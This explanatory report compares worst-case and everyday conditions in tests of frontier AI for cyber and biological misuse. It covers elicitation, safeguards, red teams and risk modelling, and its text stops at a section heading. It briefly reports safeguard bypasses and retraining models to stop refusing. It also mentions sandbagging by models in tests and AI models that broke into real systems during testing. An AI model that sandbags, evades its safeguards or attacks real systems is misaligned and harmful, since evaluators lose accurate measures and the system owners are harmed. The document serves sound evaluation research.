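# Worst-Case and Everyday Conditions in Tests of Frontier AI Capabilities

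## What worst-case and everyday conditions mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent researchers test them for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test under worst-case or everyday conditions. Worst-case conditions represent the most capable and determined misuse that the evaluators consider plausible, usually with the model's safeguards switched off. Everyday conditions are those of the released product, with its safeguards on, its actual users, and real-world defences against anyone who tries to do harm with it.

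The same model can give very different results under worst-case and everyday conditions. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable version has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Suppose two teams test such a model. The first, made up of professional security testers, switches the protections off, builds specialised software around the model, spends heavily on computing, and reports after several days that the model took over a simulated company network. The second follows a thousand ordinary subscribers to the public product for a month and reports that nobody broke into anything. Most never tried, and the model refused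 the few who did. Both reports are accurate, but a minister who reads only the first may expect a wave of attacks, and one who reads only the second may conclude that the model can't hack.

OpenAI's researchers measured a gap of this kind in 2025, before the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, run and modify). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the released version scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology and web browsing, it scored higher than human experts. Some of the increase came from the extra biology training, but the original score still greatly understated the model's knowledge of biology.

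### The basic terms

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and asks it to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, includes the words "in specific conditions" in its definition. Those conditions matter because every capability score depends on the set-up that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, argues that a capability claim is really about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers worked with the model.

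Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for that behaviour. A model's propensities don't always match its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, so it is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line, many attempts from which the tester keeps the best, and a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of work. Some evaluators also train the model further, as OpenAI did. AISI cites research in which these techniques improved performance as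 much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. When users asked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of these requests were harmless.

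Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and another group, for example, only the internet. The measured uplift depends heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares two biology results. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did practical laboratory work found that model access had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages. This shows that uplift in writing a protocol need not carry over to laboratory work, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones might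 produce different results.

### From capability to harm

Getting from a capability to an actual injury or loss takes several further steps, and risk analysts in other industries have long handled such chains by multiplication. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, bring the approach to AI. They calculate risk as how often someone sets a chain of events going, times the probability that the whole chain runs to its end, times the harm that follows. For misuse of an AI product it helps to split the middle term into three:

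**expected harm per year = number of people who try × chance they get past safeguards × chance the model's help is enough × chance defences fail × damage per success**

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to attack small businesses. Five per cent of them get past the safeguards, which leaves 50. The model's help is enough for a fifth of those, which leaves 10. The target's defences fail one time in ten, so one attack a year succeeds. If it does £1 million of damage, the expected harm is £1 million a year.

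A worst-case test of the same model deliberately removes most of this chain. Turning safeguards off sets the second factor to 1, and using an undefended practice network sets the fourth to 1. The number of people who try drops out because the testers are paid to try, and damage drops out because the test causes none. Only the third factor is left, and it may be 80% because the operator is an expert, while ordinary attackers would manage 20%. The headline "model succeeds in 80% of attempts" would then be true in each of the situations below.

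| Invented situation | People who try | Get past safeguards | Help is enough | Defences fail | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10% | £1m | £1m |
| Same model, open-weight | 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 10% | £1m | £20m |
| Public product, better-defended targets | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 1% | £1m | £0.1m |

The expected harm differs by a factor of 200 between the second row and the third, and the worst-case test can't tell them apart.

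The 80% can still matter in ordinary life, because each probability in the chain has to describe the people who have come through the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies similar probabilities for cyber and biological misuse and defines them this way. The 50 people who get past the safeguards are unlikely to be a random 50 out of the 1,000. If they are the most skilled, the model's help might be enough for 80% of them, which would raise the expected harm in the first row to £4 million. In that case the expert's score is a better guide than an average over all users.

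Anterola and colleagues also subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, so the result is uplift expressed in money. If the same 1,000 people would have done £400,000 of damage with search engines and existing hacking tools, the model in the first row has added £600,000.

Nobody can yet estimate the values in the chain with much confidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper to the work of Murray and colleagues, models nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and all the modelled factors contributed: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. But the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrations. For now the chain is more useful for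 identifying what one would need to know than for calculating risk.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on simulated networks. The networks had no active defences, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A result like this falls between a worst-case and an everyday finding. The evaluators obtained it under conditions harsher than ordinary use, and it doesn't by itself show how likely real harm is.

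### Why evaluators test the worst case

Evaluators put a lot of work into worst-case tests, even though such a test measures one factor out of five. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early case for this work in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023). They proposed that developers check new models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. In terms of the chain, they asked evaluators to suppose that someone tries and that the safeguards don't hold. They also acknowledged that the real risk depends on factors outside the AI system.

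The assumption makes sense because attackers choose their own conditions. Someone who wants to break into a bank has no reason to keep to a model's default settings or give up at the first refusal. Under OpenAI's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, the company's evaluators approximate what an adversary could get out of the model by using its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds they have.

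Some releases are also irreversible. A company can add a filter to its own website at any time, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Wallace and colleagues object to earlier open-weight releases in which developers reported only how often the model refused unsafe requests, since a determined attacker will alter the released version. So they altered gpt-oss themselves, acting as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Overall, the altered model still did worse than o3, an existing model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release. Worst-case testing can therefore also be reassuring, because if even the strongest plausible attacker gains little from a model, the third factor is small and a failure of the safeguards would do little harm.

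Safeguards fail in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. In a more recent case with larger consequences, the discovery of a technique for bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards after its release prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. An estimate of harm that relied on the original safeguards would have been out of date within weeks, while a test with safeguards off would have remained valid.

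The last reason is that people get better at using a model after its release. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason in steps could markedly improve its performance. Evaluators who watch ordinary users only in the first week may therefore miss what users can do with the model later.

### What everyday evidence is for

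None of this is enough for a government to estimate how much harm to expect. Murray and colleagues criticise the safety policies of AI companies for setting thresholds for what models can do but not for the risk itself, which leaves out how attackers behave and which targets they choose. Anyone dividing a budget between better filters, safer hospital networks and checks on orders of synthetic DNA needs to know how much each factor contributes to the risk and how much it would cost to reduce.

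The answer depends on the attacker. CSIS compares the resources needed for an attack to a ladder. Every attacker already has some rungs, and AI adds a few more. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material. The lack of such resources still stops a novice, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry may already have most of them.

Everyday evidence also reveals harms that a worst-case test would miss. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing a conspiracy theory, although their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The errors involved no attacker, and a team testing the limits of a model's hacking ability would not have found them. The set-up of the product matters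 too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and recommends testing models in the set-ups companies plan to use as well as in the worst case.

Public trust also depends on reporting the conditions of a test along with its result. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the tests had run without the public product's safeguards, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour. Readers needed to know about both the break-ins and the missing safeguards. If officials present a worst-case result as a forecast and the harm doesn't occur, people have a reason to ignore the next warning. Quoting only the reassuring everyday figures carries the opposite risk,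 that harm occurs after officials have played down the danger.

Everyday evidence also has weaknesses, because it comes late and reveals little about rare disasters. If a model brings a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that the first year passes without one, leaving the same record as a harmless model. Evaluators also can't easily get both everyday and worst-case evidence from one test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring average performance requires a large sample, while finding the upper limit requires a few well-resourced attempts in which a person may step in to clear incidental obstacles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that predicting real-world effects from test results remains difficult.

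### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, but a failure may show only that they didn't try hard enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw in one test. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

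Some models may also do worse in a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that this has appeared in experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

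Failure to elicit a capability is real evidence if a skilled team tried for months, but very little if the attempt lasted an afternoon. For misuse by people, evaluators need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, not everything it could ever do. They start with advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that evaluations at the time met the standard, and they point out that the advantage largely disappears once attackers have the model's files.

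A success also has limits, because it proves the capability only under the conditions of the test. If a model takes over an undefended network, showing that it could do the same against a bank's security staff would take further evidence. But later tests don't undo the success, whereas a model that fails now may succeed next month with a better scaffold. A lack of success is the weakest evidence of inability when nobody tried to succeed. A thousand subscribers who never tried to hack anything provide almost no evidence about whether the model could have helped them.

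## Deciding what a test is meant to show

To avoid these misreadings, an evaluator has to write down, before the test, the claim that the result is meant to support. "The model is dangerous at hacking" is too vague, because almost any result could count for or against it. A usable claim specifies who is acting, what they have, what obstacles they face and how often they succeed. A test could disprove, for example, the claim that "a junior IT worker, using the model without safeguards and with $100 of computing, can copy a protected file from an unmonitored office network in more than half of attempts."

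The wording of a claim determines which tests are relevant. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes this as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. Because the description assumes suitable tools and access, testers can equip the model generously. But the systems must be well protected, so a quick success on an undefended practice network would not settle whether the claim is true.

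Different kinds of test also support different claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three kinds in common use. The kind that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe enough, and can show only that the new model is no less safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for a skill that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as practical laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of an attack scenario, some with the model and some without. Bottleneck assessments are the easiest to read too much into, since the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that can't think up a new biological threat might still help with a step that nobody tested.

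As a general rule, test conditions should make the claim harder to support. To show that a model can't help attackers, testers should make the task easier than it would be in reality, so that a failure is meaningful evidence. The task should be at least as hard as in reality if the aim is to show that people can already do harm with a released product. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) includes the first half of this rule. It is draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a red team (a group that plays the attacker) works on a substitute task, the guidance recommends one that is at least as easy as the real harm. It also warns that cheap, easy tests may suggest a danger that more realistic ones don't confirm.

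### Eight conditions to fix in advance

A developer usually has several versions of a model: snapshots from different points in training, a version that rarely refuses, and the one it plans to sell. The low-refusal version will usually score highest on dangerous tasks, and further training in the subject can raise its score again. The Frontier Model Forum justifies testing this version by arguing that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts or some basic retraining. That argument would weaken if safeguards became much harder to defeat. Testing an early snapshot can instead understate the finished model's abilities, because the finished model may be more capable, and the Forum considers current methods for checking this unreliable.

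Testers should list safeguards separately, since "safeguards on" can mean many things. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes training, blocking harmful requests and monitoring among them. Switching them all off normally raises the result, and is the right choice for testing what the model would contribute if they failed. For a claim about the product, testers should leave every safeguard on, including account bans, and the company shouldn't quietly exempt their accounts.

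Expert operators succeed more often than amateurs because they notice when the model has gone wrong and steer it back. But they may show less uplift, since a person who could have done the job alone gains less from help. Experts are the right choice for a claim about professional criminals or states. If the worry is that a model turns amateurs into competent attackers, the test needs one group of amateurs with the model and a comparison group without it.

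Giving a model tools such as a command line or security software generally raises its score. These tools belong in the test if the people named in the claim could download, buy or build them.

A larger token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt) also improves results, sometimes steeply. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of cyber task it could handle, measured in human working time, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A large budget often isn't a worst-case assumption. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which a lone criminal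 could afford.

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Counting only the best attempt is reasonable when failure has no consequences for the attacker, as when someone searches a downloaded program for flaws at home. It is much harder to justify for an attack on a live bank, where the first failed attempt may alert the security team.

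The access a model starts with matters because an attack has stages. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker already has a way in. Skipping the break-in makes success more likely. That is fair if the claim is about what happens after a break-in, or if the attackers could get in by other means, such as buying a stolen password. The result would not support a claim that the model can break in from outside.

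As in the test of Claude Mythos Preview, these ranges have no defenders. This too makes success more likely, though nobody can say by how much without a second run that includes defenders. In this respect the ranges may be close to everyday conditions for the many small organisations that have no one watching their networks, but they leave out the main obstacle to attacking a bank.

A test can assume the worst case in some of these respects but not in others. In its July comparison, AISI left out the defenders, which favours the attacker. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and said this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. Calling the whole test "worst-case" or "realistic" would hide one of these choices.

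### The stand-in adversary

Real attackers don't take part in tests, so a red team has to stand in for them. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that if the team is at least as capable as the attackers, whatever it achieves with the model is an upper limit on what they will achieve. Redwood calls such a team a "bounding adversary". Its example is 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't do something with the model, the terrorists very likely can't either.

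A comparison between testers and attackers has to cover the whole group of attackers, because large numbers can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose ten testers each have a 5% chance of making an attack work, and a thousand amateurs each have a 0.1% chance. If they all work independently, the chance of at least one success is about 40% for the testers and 63% for the amateurs. The testers are therefore a poor stand-in for the amateurs, even though each tester is fifty times more likely to succeed.

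The NIST guidance recommends that evaluators compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker, and make up any shortfall by giving the team more access or splitting the task into easier pieces. To ensure the team has a reason to succeed, it also recommends incentives for completing the task, protection from legal liability, and members without conflicting interests. For example, a team whose employer plans to launch the model next month has some reason to search less thoroughly.

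Some attackers are too expensive for a company to imitate, such as an intelligence service with its own specialists and years to work. For some harms, a realistic imitation would itself be dangerous or unethical. The assumption also fails when the situation changes after the test. Outside researchers keep finding better ways to use models, and Redwood doubts that a developer could assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve, and restrict the model if the results get worse. Once the model's files are public, the developer can still repeat the test but can do little in response to the results.

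Even when contractors are a good stand-in for terrorists, their performance sets only an upper limit on what the terrorists could do. If the contractors succeed, the terrorists might or might not, so the result is inconclusive.

### What the rules and company policies require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has detailed requirements on elicitation. Its safety and security chapter, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. They must also match the way they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. The second requirement matters because a company could satisfy the first with a hacker's toolkit and still miss what happens when a bank connects the model to its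 customer database. But the second requirement is largely about equipment, so a company could comply without finding out how many customers attempt misuse or how well their targets defend themselves.

Under the Code, evaluation teams should also get, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for the evaluation. Signatories must separately test how well their safeguards hold up under attack, and the tests must be more thorough the more their case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards.

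NIST's voluntary guidance, last updated in a second public draft in January 2025, covers more of the range between worst-case and everyday conditions than the Code's elicitation rules do. Under it, evaluators should get the best performance they can from a model and, when interpreting the results, allow for any extra effort an attacker could have made. They should consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and built into a product. They should also look for the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. Finally, they should compare test results with what happened after similar models were released, which would add some evidence from everyday conditions.

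NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes red-team testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document on automated tests. An evaluator could follow that document carefully and still not have written down what the test is meant to show.

Companies organise their policies around thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, tries to approximate a capable adversary, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to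 meet Californian law and the EU Code. It partly overlaps with the older policy, so outsiders may have to read both to find out what standard applied to a particular test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. Its thresholds, like OpenAI's, therefore apply to the model before safeguards are added. In an independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk considers the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

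Anthropic has moved further towards estimating overall risk. Since February 2026, its policy has included Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since July and provides for external review of these reports. The reports need evidence about safeguards and use as well as capability scores.

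A written policy doesn't guarantee a thorough test. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) records that a 2024 review found some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the resulting underestimate of capabilities was probably small. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, so it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval gives testers time to do the work properly, but it also gives users more time between rounds to find methods the testers haven't tried.

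For outsiders, the published details of a test are better evidence than the policy behind it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' disclosures with the Code's requirements. It notes, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits in the cyber tests, and that some of its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reported results over five attempts. Such details help readers begin to judge whether the testers matched a plausible attacker.

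### Results with and without safeguards

A test with safeguards on can miss knowledge the model contains, as it did when the released gpt-oss scored 0.0. For today's customers, a model that refuses to answer is no more helpful than one that lacks the knowledge. The difference matters if someone bypasses the refusals or steals the model, or if the company builds a more knowledgeable successor with the same safeguards. A test without safeguards, however, can't show whether any customer could reach the dangerous knowledge.

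In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that companies should publish both results, and they found that most published only one. They illustrated the point with four models from 2024. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

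| Model | Correct on harmless questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar figures in the first column, though GPT-4o gave out its knowledge far more readily. In the second column, o1's figure is similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but a failure of o1's safeguards would have exposed more knowledge. The table is useful as a demonstration of the method, not as a safety ranking, because the models are long out of date and the researchers chose their cut-offs for acceptable risk arbitrarily.

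Publishing both numbers carries risks. Readers will be tempted to multiply them, which gives the wrong answer if the people who get past the safeguards are also the most skilled. A detailed account of dangerous abilities may interest attackers. Each outside team that receives an unprotected version of the model also creates another place where someone could steal it, a risk that the EU Code tells companies to guard against. Bowen and colleagues partly address the worry about detail by suggesting that a company could, at a minimum, disclose only whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Readers would still learn more from that than from a refusal rate alone.

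### Why open-weight models are different

For an open-weight model, a test result obtained with safeguards on describes only the users who leave them on. Anyone else can remove them, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and the developer can't monitor or recall private copies. If further training uncovers a dangerous ability in the laboratory, the same ability is available to anyone who can do that training or download the retrained model. Safeguards therefore don't separate worst-case from everyday conditions, though the two still differ because most people who download the model will have no wish to attack anyone, and potential targets may have defences.

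Worst-case tests of closed models are also more relevant to ordinary life because open-weight models catch up to closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two sets of tests. The first had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which gives the four months. AISI also ran models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker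 evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got round this with little effort. Cost wasn't much of a barrier either. A full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

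Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports a lag of about 5.7 months on a separate set of cyber tasks, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the gap in general abilities at four to eight months. But a gap in months can mislead when progress is uneven, because a model six months behind may be much less capable if the leading models have just made a large jump. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early test of the next major open model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models.

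An evaluator who tests a closed model might write two claims, one about the current product and one about a similar model that anyone can later run without safeguards. The second claim needs a date and a wide margin of error.

### One cyber test in three versions

In this example, the task is to copy a marked dummy file from a protected server on a simulated office network for an accounting firm with 50 staff. All the settings below are invented, and each column describes a test that an evaluator could defend.

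| | Worst case | In between | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | A well-funded expert team can get the file | A junior IT worker with an unprotected model gets the file more than half the time | Fewer than 1 in 100 amateurs who try with the public product get the file |
| **Model version** | Rarely refuses, with extra cyber training | Rarely refuses | As released |
| **Safeguards** | Off | Off | On, including account bans |
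| **Operator** | Professional security testers | IT workers with one or two years' experience | Adults with basic computer skills |
| **Tools** | Custom-built software | Free software | Whatever the product includes |
| **Token budget** | 500 million per attempt | 100 million per attempt | Normal subscription limits |
| **Attempts** | 10, and the best one counts | 20 people, one attempt each | 299 people, one week each |
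| **Starting access** | A staff account | A staff account | None |
| **Defenders** | None | Automatic alerts that end the attempt | Automatic alerts and security staff |
| **Result that supports the claim** | 1 success | At least 15 successes | No successes |

The numbers in the last row follow from the claims. One success is enough to show that something is possible. To show that it happens more than half the time, the evaluators need a result that luck would rarely produce. If the true rate were exactly half, 15 or more successes out of 20 would occur only about 2% of the time. The everyday claim, that success is rare, needs the most participants. If 1 amateur in 100 could get the file, the chance that all 299 failed would be just under 5%. This is almost twice as many participants as the 153 in the laboratory trial, which helps to explain why everyday tests are uncommon.

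Even the everyday version of the test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because every participant attempts the task. Estimating how many real customers would attempt it requires other evidence, such as the company's monitoring.

If the expert team succeeds and all the amateurs fail, the evaluators won't know why, since all eight conditions changed at once. Testing every combination would take 256 tests, even with only two settings for each condition. Starting from the worst case and changing one condition at a time takes far fewer. If the evaluators can afford only one more run, IT defenders would be a sensible first addition, because that run would address the question that AISI had to leave open about Mythos Preview.

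## Finding the most a model can do

The worst-case column of that example assumes that testers get the model's best performance. That depends on elicitation, which mostly means finding out why the model failed, removing the cause and trying again. Testers usually start with the steps that take the least effort, because they can stop as soon as the model does what they were worried about.

### The steps, from cheap to expensive

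Testers first measure a baseline, which is the model's score with a plain prompt and standard settings. Without it, they can't tell what their later work added. The elicitation protocol that the AI Security Institute introduced in July 2025 also includes a small pilot study, which takes few resources and can expose faults in the test itself. The NAAIMES best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), adds a check against the developer's published scores, since a company that hosts someone else's model may be running a degraded copy.

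Next, testers fix obvious failures. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the model's instructions, have a simple fix that works across tasks. Real failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between. If a model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget, telling it to hurry may cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers may correct spurious failures even during the final test, but they must count real ones in the score. METR called these guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

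Finding such failures means reading transcripts, which is slow. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on the harder puzzles. Two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although AISI had told them to use one in every turn. Pass rates alone would not have distinguished these problems from a lack of skill.

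Improving prompts takes staff time and a little computing. Testers remove ambiguities, ask the model for a plan, or have another model suggest rewordings. Providing tools and an agent program (the scaffold described earlier) takes more engineering. METR's minimum is a command line, space for the model to reason in writing, and a way to manage tasks too long to fit in its context window.

AI can now do some of that engineering. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones and produced large, reliable gains. The gains shrank as the weaker model's own ability rose, because it made fewer errors for the scaffold to correct and gave more right answers for it to spoil. Most of the remaining errors involved nested beliefs and deception, or inferring someone's goals, which the strong models couldn't fully reduce to rules.

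Testers can also run several attempts or several copies, though each one adds to the cost. Keeping the best attempt helps if the model is sometimes right and someone can recognise the right answer. Letting copies vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the same wrong answer half the time, voting will make its results worse.

Making a version of a model that doesn't refuse requires access to the model's files and further training. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed about the same.

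The last and most expensive step is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Either method can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones, so the result shows what someone could train the model to do, which may be more than it could do at release.

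### Guarding against inflated scores

This trial and error can also push a score too high. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63% by luck, but it would score around 50% on 50 new tasks. AISI's protocol guards against this overfitting with standard machine learning rules. Testers keep the material used for tuning separate from the material used for the final score, and check whether the two differ in kind.

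NAAIMES, citing AISI's protocol, gives a starting point for splitting the tasks. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70–80% of the total, and keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final score. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones is a warning sign of overfitting. METR adds that an overfitted scaffold can also lower the final score, so testers should try a less specialised scaffold if they suspect a problem.

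Leaked test data also inflates scores, because the model may have seen the answers in training or may find them online during the test. Keeping questions private helps with the first problem. For the second, evaluators can cut off internet access or scan transcripts for cheating. When OpenAI's cyber tests needed a browser, the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions, and they saw no cheating. METR wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation, before anyone discards a high score. Without that evidence, people could too easily dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming that the model had seen the answers.

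AISI's researchers also record what didn't work, which stops colleagues from repeating it. Some of the protocol still depends on skill and judgment, and AISI describes its advice on the more intuitive parts as evolving norms.

### How far weak elicitation can mislead

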